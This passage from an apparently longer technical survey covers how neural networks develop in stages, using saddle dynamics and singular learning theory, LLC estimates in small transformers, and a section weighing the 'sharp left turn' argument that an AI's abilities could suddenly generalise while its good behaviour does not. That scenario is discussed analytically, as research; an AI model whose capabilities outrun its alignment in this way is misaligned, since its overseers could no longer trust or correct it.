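The two causes of delay are easy to separate in the two-weight chain. Suppose a Bayesian learner receives noisy samples of the target, with an average loss per sample of (1 − *ab*)²/2 plus a constant. After 20 samples, the loss term reduces the probability of weights near the origin by a factor of about 22,000 relative to weights on the curve of solutions. The complexity term reduces the probability of the solutions by a factor of only about 4.5, so the learner has effectively left the origin. Gradient flow on the same average loss stays on its plateau until time 7.8 if both weights start at 0.0001 and until about 17 if they start at 10⁻⁸, and more data would not shorten either delay.

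The delay before a Bayesian transition depends on the amount of data and on the gaps in loss and complexity, while the time spent near a saddle depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and how strongly the data push the network away. If a plateau changes length when only the initialization scale changes, as it does in deep linear networks, slow escape from a saddle is the better explanation. If training longer on the same data does not produce a transition but adding data does, the Bayesian explanation becomes more plausible.

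The two theories still share much of their geometry. The idle and duplicate units that create saddles also lower λ, because they leave some weights free to vary. Researchers who study saddles have had to measure complexity differently for each architecture, and Lau and colleagues suggest that the LLC and the free energy could provide a common description. However, they define the LLC at a local minimum, whereas a saddle has lower loss nearby. In the toy model, estimates made with the usual settings ranked the solutions correctly but were negative at the most degenerate critical points, although a true learning coefficient cannot be negative.

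Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so samples and steps increase together, and the timing of a transition does not show whether a lack of data or slow growth delayed it. Changing the batch size partly separates these causes. If only the number of samples mattered, a transition would come after the same number of tokens at any batch size. If only the number of steps mattered, doubling the batch size would double the number of tokens. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues found that doubling the batch size increased the number of tokens by 55 per cent, which matches neither case. Larger batches also make the gradient less noisy, which could itself affect the timing, so this figure does not show how much each cause contributed to the delay.

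## Developmental stages found in transformers, 2023 to 2026

In the toy model of superposition, the estimated LLC stepped up each time the loss dropped. If transformers behaved the same way, the LLC could reveal transitions that are not visible in a smooth loss curve. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve went flat, and most of these stages matched a recognisable change in what the network did or how it did it. Later studies extended the approach to single attention heads, other tasks and reinforcement learning. Nearly all of this work involves Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to neural networks.

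### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

A transformer has far too many weights for anyone to measure the volume of its low-loss region directly. Lau and colleagues instead take a random walk around the checkpoint's weights, w*, and record how much the loss rises. Each step changes the current weights w by

−(ε/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance ε.

The gradient term, ∇L, moves the weights towards lower loss. The term with γ pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. Here *n* is the number of samples, and β sets how much the loss counts compared with the noise. This method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, costs about as much per step as ordinary training. The estimate is

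λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

If many nearby settings are almost as good as w*, the walk reaches them easily and the estimate is low. For a single weight with no pull, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is *w*² and 1/(4nβ) when it is *w*⁴. This gives estimates of 1/2 and 1/4, which are the true values.

The walk needs careful tuning. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges. If the steps are too small, the walk doesn't explore enough, and if the pull is too weak, the weights move to a better solution elsewhere. Settings that work for the final checkpoint can fail for earlier ones. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a variant that adapts the step size to each weight.

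Lau and his co-authors tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true LLC is known from theory, and found it accurate. In an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. The estimator cannot be checked in the same way on transformers, because their true LLC is generally unknown. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds.

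Hoogland and colleagues also departed from the recommended β of 1/log *n*. With a million samples, that would make nβ about 72,000, which forces the walk to take tiny steps. They replaced *n* with the batch size, which was 100 for the language model, so nβ was only 21.7. An estimate of 10 would then mean that the loss during the walk averaged 0.46 nats higher than at the checkpoint. The LLC describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, so an estimate made this way measures degeneracy on a much coarser scale.

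### Away from a minimum

A network in the middle of training is rarely at the local minimum that the definition of the LLC requires. From most other points the walk can find lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. The pull limits this, at a price that the two-weight chain makes visible. When nβ is large, the estimate at the saddle at the origin is approximately

−(nβ)² / (γ² − (nβ)²),

as long as γ is greater than nβ. With a weaker pull, the weights run off towards the solutions. At the solution *a* = *b* = 1, where the true LLC is 0.5, the estimate is approximately nβ/(2nβ + γ).

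| Strength of the pull, γ | Estimate at the saddle | Estimate at the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2nβ | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10nβ | −0.01 | 0.08 |

A stronger pull brings the estimate at the saddle closer to zero, but it also shrinks the estimate at the solution. The solution is still estimated to be more complex than the saddle. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, likewise trust the order of their estimates for transformers but do not guarantee the values.

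Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough. They say this is surprising and that they have no theory to explain it. They raise the possibility that the estimate describes a different landscape, in which the current weights are at rest.

### Turning a curve into stages

In the Bayesian account, the posterior concentrates on one solution and later shifts to another with a different complexity. Hoogland and colleagues expected these shifts to be gradual in a transformer, with a brief pause at each solution. They therefore placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve was flat. Each stage is the rise or fall between two boundaries, so a flat point in the LLC curve is not the same as a long plateau in the loss.

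To find the boundaries, they smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. At a peak or a trough, the slope passes through zero and the boundary is clear. Where the curve only levels off before rising again, the slope may never reach zero, so they accepted the flattest point if its slope was below a chosen tolerance.

The stage boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the time scale. For instance, a curve that rises by 1 every 1,000 steps has a slope, measured against the natural logarithm of the step number, of 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so a fixed tolerance is a hundred times stricter at the later step. Hoogland and colleagues list these sensitivities but reply that once the settings are fixed, the procedure finds the boundaries without further human judgement. This prevents anyone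 from shifting a single boundary to fit a known event, but researchers could still choose settings that make the whole division look sensible.

Repeating the training is a better safeguard. Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their two transformers five times, with different starting weights and data order. All five language models went through the same first four stages, and in three of them the last stage split into further parts. The five regression models all went through the same five stages, with little variation in timing. The divisions are therefore not accidents of one run, although all the runs shared the same architecture and rule for finding boundaries.

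### A language model in five stages

The language model has two layers of attention heads, no fully connected layers and about 3 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and found these stages:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions come to match bigram frequencies, meaning how often each token follows the current one |
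| 900 to 6,500 | The model starts to use the positions of tokens and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads in the first layer begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer, and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The researchers measured each change differently. The model's predictions matched bigram frequencies best near step 900, when they were only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible match. Deleting positional information barely affected the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. For the induction heads, the researchers used sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token.

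The parts of the induction circuit began to connect during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed signs of induction. The second-layer heads that would later become induction heads started to read from the same internal directions that the future previous-token heads wrote to. This suggests that heads that depend on one another can develop before any of them is complete. However, the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already seen the finished circuit, and an observer at step 6,000 would not have known.

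The order of the stages also bears on whether a deep network can act like a shallower one during training. Olsson and colleagues had found that fully trained models without attention layers predict from bigrams, while models with one layer also use short combinations of tokens. The two-layer model showed similar behaviours in turn during a single training run. Wang and colleagues later found that it diverges from a one-layer model at around the third stage. A network may therefore start using its layers one after another, as Zhang and colleagues had suspected. The similarity in behaviour does not show that the weights passed near a saddle inherited from a smaller network.

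Each of these changes took time. The last part of the induction circuit formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, half of the training up to that point. Each stage is a period of development, so a boundary between two stages does not mean that an ability suddenly appeared there.

### When a network becomes simpler

The estimated LLC fell during the language model's third stage. It fell for longer periods in the second transformer, which has about 50,000 parameters. That transformer learned in-context regression, the task from the study of linear attention, in which each sequence follows its own linear rule.

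For the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to ignore the context and predict values close to zero. This is the best guess for a model that doesn't use the examples, because the rules average out to zero. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to infer the rule from the examples, and its LLC rose. The LLC then fell over two periods, from step 40,000 to 126,000 and from 126,000 to 320,000. The model kept improving on typical sequences but became worse at in-context learning when the inputs were unusually large. The researchers found no significant change after that.

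During the two stages of falling complexity, many weights in the last normalisation step, which rescales the network's internal signals, went to zero. The model's predictions then depended on only a handful of internal dimensions. Many other weights no longer affected the output, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

To test whether a simpler measurement would have sufficed, they also tracked the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, which describe how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. These revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. From about step 20,000, the curvature decreased while the LLC was still rising. The LLC therefore captures information that these two statistics miss, although two of the boundaries were already visible in the loss.

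Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, found a case where the simplification is easier to understand. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. In the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose. Both then levelled off while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the numbers between them, the loss fell a little further, and the LLC fell too.

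When the numbers in the lists were closer together, the division did not last. One head took over copying all the numbers, while the other came to work against it and slightly adjusted its output. The LLC fell further during this change, and the network became much worse at sorting lists with wider gaps. A drop in complexity can therefore mean that the solution has become more specialised rather than more general.

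The division of labour between heads also appeared without weight decay, so the simplification does not require an explicit penalty on large weights. But the LLC also fell slightly in a single-head transformer, where no such division is possible, so the division may not account for the whole drop.

The list-sorting study also shows that the rule for boundaries can miss part of a model's development. Urdshals and Urdshals chose their stages from several measurements and by inspecting the heads. They note that they would have missed the period in which the heads overlapped if they had relied only on peaks and troughs.

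Neither theory of stages fully explains falling complexity. In deep linear networks that start from small weights, rank increases from one saddle to the next. Diagonal networks can discard an input that they learned earlier, but in the worked example the network exchanged one active input for two, so the number of active inputs still rose. Hoogland and colleagues point out that, in the Bayesian account, a fall in λ at constant loss lowers the free energy. However, if a solution is simpler and at least as accurate, the leading terms of the formula favour it at every sample size, so they don't explain why it arrives late. The delay has to come from the lower-order terms or from the slowness of gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

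The same difficulty arises with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns a simpler general rule. There is also a precedent in the language model BERT, where two measures of complexity rose and then fell as the model learned to attend to grammatical relations.

### The complexity of single heads

A change in a few heads can go unnoticed in an estimate for the whole network, just as a single skill can in the total loss. Wang and colleagues therefore let only one head's weights vary during the random walk and kept all other weights fixed. They also measured the loss on chosen kinds of text instead of the whole training set. They applied both refinements to the same kind of two-layer language model as before.

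The LLC curves of the attention heads looked alike at first, then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions at the end of training. Among the second-layer heads, those that had memorised many token combinations had a high LLC, while those that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had a low one. By this measure, a general rule can be less complex than a set of memorised patterns, though the comparison comes from one small architecture.

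Wang and colleagues also used the refined estimates to make a successful prediction. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the model's predictions tended to worsen most on punctuation and other structural symbols, while disabling the other head affected different text. Their prediction was about what a head did, not when a future transition would occur.

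They also found that some attention heads changed roles during training. Some first-layer heads began by memorising simple token combinations on their own. From about the third stage, these heads lost some of this information and began to support second-layer heads that handled more complex patterns. One second-layer head learned to close brackets. By the end of training, it needed little help from these first-layer heads to close a single pair of brackets, but it relied on them for nested brackets. A component's function at the end of training may therefore not reveal what it contributed earlier.

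### A general method that fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied what determines whether a network learns a general method or memorises. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on in-context regression, using rules drawn from a fixed set whose size they varied.

Such a network can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new rules, or it can memorise the training rules and work out which of them best fit the examples. Memorisation gives a lower loss on the training rules but fails on others.

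| Rules in the set | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to memorisation |
| 16 to 128 | Towards the general method, then to memorisation |
| 182 or 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | To the general method, and stays there |

Earlier researchers had observed the temporary general method. Carroll and colleagues explain it as a changing balance between loss and complexity. With very few rules, memorisation is simpler and more accurate, so training does not favour any other method. As the number of rules grows, memorisation becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. The network then reaches the simpler general method first and leaves it only after more training. In the Bayesian formula, if doubling the number of rules halved the loss gap and doubled the complexity gap, the value of *n*/log *n* at which the odds are even would rise fourfold.

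They tested this by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks. As predicted, the memorising networks' LLC increased with the number of rules and overtook the general method's LLC around the set size where the general method began to appear temporarily. This supports the explanation more strongly than a match between two curves would, because the explanation required a particular order of complexities, which the measurements could have contradicted.

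Two results fit less well. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising above 32 rules, which may mean that they memorised the larger sets only approximately. The Bayesian formula implies that networks should always eventually stop using the general method, but those with 362 or more rules never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change, or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference, but their preliminary analysis did not determine which.

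The study also shows that a network can learn a general method and then lose it with further training. This can happen if the training data favour memorisation strongly enough, even while the training loss continues to improve.

### Reinforcement learning

All these networks learned from examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended singular learning theory to this setting. They replaced the loss with regret, which is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the reward the policy earns. The probability of a policy's weights then becomes proportional to

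e^(−nG) × (prior probability),

where G is the regret estimated from *n* recorded episodes.

Recorded episodes depend on the policy that produced them. An agent that always turns left, for example, collects no evidence about turning right. Elliott and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each episode by how much more or less likely it would be under the policy they were evaluating. Under certain technical conditions, they proved a version of the free energy formula for regret, which predicts that learning moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

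The prediction was tested on an agent that searches for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes, and in the other episodes it could be anywhere. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it moved reliably towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At both transitions, regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply.

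The agent's second policy, always heading for the corner, was a shortcut that worked whenever the cheese was there. A test using only those episodes could not have distinguished it from the final policy. The theorem concerns the Bayesian posterior, while the agent learned by gradient-based training, so the experiment shows that the theorem and the training agreed in one small environment. It does not establish that reinforcement learning on large models proceeds the same way.

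### Prediction, cause and scale

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI systems, describes the evidence from the LLC as largely retrospective. Researchers detect transitions after training and match them to known events, and nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. In the language model, Hoogland and colleagues knew from earlier work that induction heads were likely to form. They also used several measurements to look for changes in each stage, which made finding a match more likely. Repeating the search with stage boundaries placed at arbitrary steps would show how often such matches occur by chance.

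They reply that the LLC has a practical advantage over measurements designed for one mechanism, because it can detect a change before anyone knows what to look for. Someone still has to find out what changed. In the language model, for example, the method marks off a final stage in which nobody identified a significant change.

Lee and colleagues proposed another signal that might help detect transitions. In their Bayesian model, one term in the influence between training examples is proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of the new solution. This term peaks when the old and new solutions are equally likely, but it already reaches 36 per cent of its peak when *p* is 0.1. A Bayesian learner would therefore show signs of a transition before it was half complete. Gradient descent follows only one setting of the weights, so ordinary training may not show the same early signs.

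In language models, Lee and colleagues found that the influence of tokens with a structural role, such as delimiters and repeated patterns, changed suddenly around the known stages. They also retrained the two-matrix linear network with particular examples removed only for short periods, and the removal did the most damage when it coincided with the predicted peak in influence. This is causal evidence that the timing of data matters during a stage, but not that the LLC controls the stage.

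The word "drives" in Hoogland and colleagues' title is stronger than their results support, and they leave establishing a causal link to future work. The LLC depends on the weights, so almost any substantial change in a network's structure could alter it. A simultaneous change in the two is therefore weak evidence that degeneracy causes the new structure. The list-sorting experiments have the same limitation, because changing the gaps between numbers in the data changed both the final mechanism and the LLC. *Patterning* (2026) takes a more direct approach by treating the LLC as a target and linking it to the choice of training data, but changing the data could still affect the mechanism independently of the LLC.

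It is also unclear whether this method would find stages in much larger models. Lau and colleagues ran the LLC estimator on linear networks with 100 million parameters, far more than the models in which Hoogland and colleagues found stages. Hoogland and colleagues' language model has about 3 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of the size of the largest model that Olsson and colleagues followed. Estimating its LLC at all checkpoints took about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as their experience suggests, the same procedure would take about 200,000 hours for a model with 3 billion. They later used fewer random walks, which reduced the time to about 2 hours per training run on Google's specialised AI chips, so computing time alone need not rule out larger studies.

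Hoogland and colleagues describe their two transformers as case studies and do not claim that other networks develop in the same stages. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the whole network's LLC enough to form a separate stage. Detecting a smaller change may require estimating the LLC for single heads or particular kinds of data, so researchers would need some idea of where to look.

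## What the theories imply for a reasoning core, 2022 to 2026

The claim that an AI system could suddenly acquire general reasoning comes mainly from essays on AI safety. Their arguments rely on human evolution and analogies with mathematics, and give little indication of how many training steps the change would take. The theories of saddles and of Bayesian learning can offer more guidance on this, given an assumption about what kind of thing the reasoning core is. Experiments on how language models learn to check and correct their own reasoning provide a partial test.

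### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that some AI system will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, without specific training for its most skilled feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies many separate facts about counting apples, so training on any of these tasks should move systems towards general competence. His main evidence is that humans reached the Moon although natural selection had not selected them for building rockets.

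Soares worries about this change mostly because he expects a system's good behaviour to generalise less well than its abilities. That claim could be true or false whether the abilities arrive in an hour or over several years. He also admits that his view is hard to test in advance. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say beforehand which thresholds.

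*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, just as a machine either is or isn't Turing-complete (able to run any computation). The reasoning core would be a procedure that can plan with any newly formed concept without first learning by trial and error how to use it.

Ruthenis distinguishes when the core forms inside the network from when its effects become visible. At first the core might have little influence on what the network does. But if it forms in a model that is already large and capable, its effects could become visible only a few training steps later. Ruthenis likens the transition to grokking, where a mechanism builds up gradually inside a network and performance then improves abruptly.

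This description is close to the saddle account, in which slow hidden growth also comes before a fast visible change. The analogy with Turing-completeness is weaker, because whether a machine can run any computation is a yes-or-no property of its design, while a trained network can carry out a procedure more or less reliably, just as *ab* in the two-weight chain can take any value between 0 and 1.

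A commenter in the discussion of Ruthenis's essay objected that even some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete. General-purpose computers have been Turing-complete for decades, yet people still have to find each useful program. By analogy, a general planning procedure might be easy to obtain, but every new skill could still take a lot of work to learn, because most of that work is accumulating concepts and methods.

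Ruthenis replied with the example of a person who has forgotten tic-tac-toe but, given the rules and an hour to think, can see that the centre square is a good choice before playing a game. The commenter saw this as ordinary planning with learned concepts, which other animals also do to some extent. They disagree partly about how much data a new skill still requires once the core exists, which an experiment could measure.

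In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the evolutionary evidence and attributes the human jump to culture. Other animals lose what they have learned when they die, so they pass on progress only through their genes. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

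AI developers already put most of their computing power into a single long training run, so Pope sees no comparable reserve to draw on. He accepts that progress could still accelerate, for example if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data. But he finds no reason in human evolution to expect a sudden gain in generality unless the training data become broader too.

Other writers disputed both parts of this argument. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his rule that a precedent stops counting once people understand its mechanism and find that the mechanism does not apply to AI. It argues that this rule would eliminate most arguments from comparable cases.

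Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reviews the dispute and agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He still expects a large change once AI systems can add to their own knowledge the way a group of mathematicians could if locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. The mathematicians would produce ideas, judge which ones make sense and build on those. Byrnes argues that Pope considers how humans and models transmit ideas but neglects the work of judging ideas and building on them.

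Byrnes did not think that the models available when he wrote combined these abilities to a significant degree. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years, and suggests that a better learning algorithm could cause it. The theories of plateaus describe progress within one run under a fixed algorithm, so they apply to the version of the claim in which the core forms during a run and have little bearing on the more gradual version.

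### A core that behaves like one mode

If the core behaves like a single mode in a linear network, the time at which it appears depends on its strength and its starting size. When the same input pattern predicts something in K separate groups of outputs, with strength *s* in each, the combined mode has strength *s*√K. A pattern shared by 100 domains is thus ten times as strong as the same pattern in one domain. If both modes start at size 10⁻⁶ and the single-domain mode has strength 1, the shared mode reaches half its final size at time 0.8, compared with 6.9 for the single-domain mode.

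A mechanism that is useful across all the training data should therefore be among the first things a network learns. Induction heads fit this prediction, since they work for any pair of tokens and form early in pretraining. A reasoning core that forms late would fit it only if the network receives almost no gradient towards the core before learning something else.

The exact solutions for linear networks do not cover such a dependence, but a small extension shows what it could look like. Multiply the core's growth rate by *g*, the fraction of some prerequisite that the network has already learned:

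du/dt = 2g u(s − u).

The table gives the result for a core of strength 10 and a prerequisite of strength 0.1, both starting at 10⁻⁶.

| What the network learns | Half height at | 10–90% rise takes |
|---|---|---|
| The core, if it needs no prerequisite | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The prerequisite | 58 | 22 |
| The core, if it needs the prerequisite | 49 | 1.5 |

The dependent core appears about 60 times later than it otherwise would, and its rise takes only 3 per cent of the wait, compared with more than a third for an ordinary mode that arrives at a similar time. The core is so strong that it is half formed when the network has learned 15 per cent of the prerequisite. Of all the cases the saddle theory suggests, this one comes closest to a sharp left turn. The core rises quickly because of the usefulness that Soares emphasises, and it rises late because the prerequisite is missing.

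The core would form with little warning. At time 40, with four-fifths of the wait over, it has reached about two millionths of its final strength. It passes 1 per cent at time 47 and reaches half its final strength less than 2 units later, so only very frequent checkpoints would catch it half-formed.

Predicting when a reasoning core will form requires measuring how strongly the training data favour it, how large its components already are, and how far its prerequisites have developed. Rawal and DeWeese could calculate the influence of the data directly for the first plateau of a deep network, because the first thing their networks learn is a linear direction in the inputs. For a later mechanism, calculating the gradient towards it requires knowing what the mechanism is. Nobody has identified a reasoning core, so these quantities can't be measured for one.

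If the core were a unit of the kind found in linear attention, the time at which it appeared in training would also depend on the random starting weights, since the unit with the largest starting weights grows first. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that one unit outgrows the others even more strongly when its response depends on a higher power of its weights. With such a core, repeated runs on the same data would acquire it at noticeably different times. If the data determined the timing, as in linear networks, the runs would roughly agree. Researchers could test this in small models with any mechanism they already know how to detect.

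### A core with many parts

General reasoning may well need several parts in different layers, as the induction circuit does. If each part is useful on its own, the reasoning core should form in steps, as in-context learning does in linear attention with separate key and query weights. In a language model, most of these steps would be too small to see in the total loss, because the *n*-th skill removes only about *a*/*n* of the remaining loss.

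The opposite extreme is a core whose parts are worthless until all of them are present. A chain of ten weights, which has to return its input unchanged, gives an idea of the difficulty. While the weights are small and equal, each one grows as

da/dt ≈ a⁹,

because its gradient contains the other nine as factors. If they all start at 0.1, they need about 12 million units of time to approach full size. If they all start at 0.5, they need about 32.

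Gradient descent is therefore very unlikely to build a core of this kind from nothing. It could do so if the parts first developed for other reasons, such as each helping with a simpler task. The final assembly could then be fast. A small example is the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, in which the parts of the induction circuit began to connect before the model showed any sign of induction.

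This possibility partly supports both sides of the debate about the sharp left turn. Many ordinary skills would have to develop gradually before the core could form, as Pope and the critics of a threshold would expect. But combining those skills could add a general ability much faster than the network acquired the parts. To predict when this would happen, researchers would need a list of the parts, the current strength of each, and a measure of how much each contributes alone. They have such a list only for circuits they have already found, such as the induction circuit.

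### A core as a Bayesian solution

In the Bayesian account, the switch to a more complex solution is sharp if the gap in complexity is large, and a general reasoning mechanism might well create a large gap. When the switch happens depends on the gaps in both complexity and loss. In the earlier example, with a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.001 per sample, the odds were even at about 117,000 samples. If the true complexity gap is twice as large and the true loss gap half as large, that point moves to about 527,000 samples. Nobody can measure either gap until the solution has been found, because measuring the loss gap requires a network with the core and a comparable one without it, and estimating the LLC requires a set of weights to start from.

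If the reasoning core is a compact general procedure that replaces thousands of separate rules of thumb, the network could become simpler as well as more accurate. The free energy formula gives no reason for such a solution to arrive late. In experiments by Carroll and colleagues, networks also reached the general method first when it was the simpler one. The Bayesian account therefore predicts a late switch only if the core adds complexity, perhaps because the network keeps its old rules alongside the new procedure. Otherwise, the delay would have to come from the path that gradient descent takes.

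### Starting from a trained network

Most of these calculations assume that training starts from tiny weights, but developers of reasoning models usually start from a pretrained language model and train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The pretrained weights are already far from the saddle at the origin, so the formulas for the first plateau do not apply.

Later plateaus are still possible, since linear networks that start from large, low-rank weights also go through them. More generally, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that in architectures that can show saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the strength of feature learning depends on how close the starting weights are to an invariant manifold with few effective units. Applying this to a pretrained model would require measuring how close its weights are to a manifold that is too simple for the new task. Softmax attention complicates this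 because its only known embedded saddles involve exact copies of a head.

Adding heads to linear attention shortens the plateaus between learning steps. If the same held for language models, larger ones would learn more smoothly, the opposite of what people usually fear about scale. But this result is for a simplified form of attention trained from random weights, so it is weak evidence about a pretrained transformer.

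Reinforcement learning also changes what the network optimises. Elliott and colleagues write out the standard update, in which each attempt moves the weights in the direction that makes it more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. An attempt the model never makes therefore has no effect on the weights.

A model with one adjustable number shows what follows. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and learns by changing the logarithm of its odds of success. Gradient flow on the average reward then gives

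dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

| Starting success rate | Success rate reaches 50% at | Rise from 10 to 90% takes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 27 |
| 1% | 108 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 27 |

A pretrained model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts improves without an initial plateau. One that succeeds once in a thousand attempts hardly changes for a long time and then improves in what looks like a jump, although the rise itself takes as long as it does for the first model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used, compares several attempts at the same problem and scales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. With 16 attempts per problem, this makes early growth about four times faster, but when successes are rare, the wait is still inversely proportional to the starting success rate.

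The calculation treats one problem in isolation. In a real model, success on easy problems can improve performance on harder ones and shorten the wait. Even so, the calculation implies that sudden improvement is more plausible for behaviour that is very rare in the pretrained model than for behaviour that is already common. Researchers can measure how common the behaviour is before training begins, and claims about sudden reasoning need that measurement.

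### Self-correction during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) measured one component of reasoning before any reinforcement learning. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint a question and a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, usually followed by the word "Wait", and checked whether the model could still reach the right answer.

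In the "situational" tests, the faulty reasoning was correct reasoning into which another model had inserted small mistakes, such as an arithmetic error. In the "self-reflection" tests, it was the checkpoint's own earlier failed attempt. The questions came from six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In one example, a partly trained 32-billion-parameter model gave the wrong input for a short computer program, then wrote that it thought its answer was wrong and corrected itself.

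The 40 checkpoints and six datasets gave 240 combinations. Checkpoints corrected at least one inserted mistake in 231 of these and at least one of their own mistakes in 154. A single lucky answer was enough for a combination to count, even though one of the situational datasets has 8,223 questions. The self-reflection datasets are much smaller, some with only about 50 questions, and contain only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had originally answered wrongly. This makes a score of zero more likely and may explain part of the difference.

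Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of pretraining compute, and the researchers describe the ability as appearing early and improving steadily. A steady rise on a logarithmic scale means that a model gains as much between 1 and 2 trillion tokens as between 2 and 4 trillion.

The correlation alone does not show that the rise was gradual. If accuracy were flat except for a single jump in the middle of the range, evenly spread checkpoints would still give a correlation of 0.87. The checkpoints are also too far apart to capture a short transition. Forty checkpoints across three models come to about 13 each, or roughly one every 300 billion tokens for a model trained on 4 trillion, so a transition as short as the formation of induction heads would fall between two of them.

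The measure also mixes self-correction with general skill. Essential AI's researchers counted every correct answer as some kind of reflection, even if the model never mentioned the mistake. A model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch would therefore count as reflecting, and its score would rise as it got better at arithmetic. To separate the two, they used another language model to detect answers that explicitly acknowledged an error. As pretraining continued, these answers became more common and made up a larger share of the successful corrections, so the improvement does not come only from solving problems from scratch.

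This kind of self-correction appeared in all the domains tested, as one would expect if they shared a mechanism. It apparently grew over a large part of pretraining, which fits many parts or a slowly strengthening mechanism better than a core that forms late and in one quick step. Comparing the timing across domains would test whether one mechanism was responsible. If a core formed at a particular point, scores for code, mathematics and general knowledge should all start rising faster then, even from different levels. If each domain improved at its own time, separate skills would be the simpler explanation.

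### The "aha moment" in reinforcement learning

The best-known claim of a sudden change in a reasoning model concerns R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the required format. The model's answers grew longer and its performance improved. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model began to reconsider what it had written. Passages where it does this often begin with "wait" or "alternatively". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports that reflective words became several times more frequent during this training, and that "wait" appeared abruptly.

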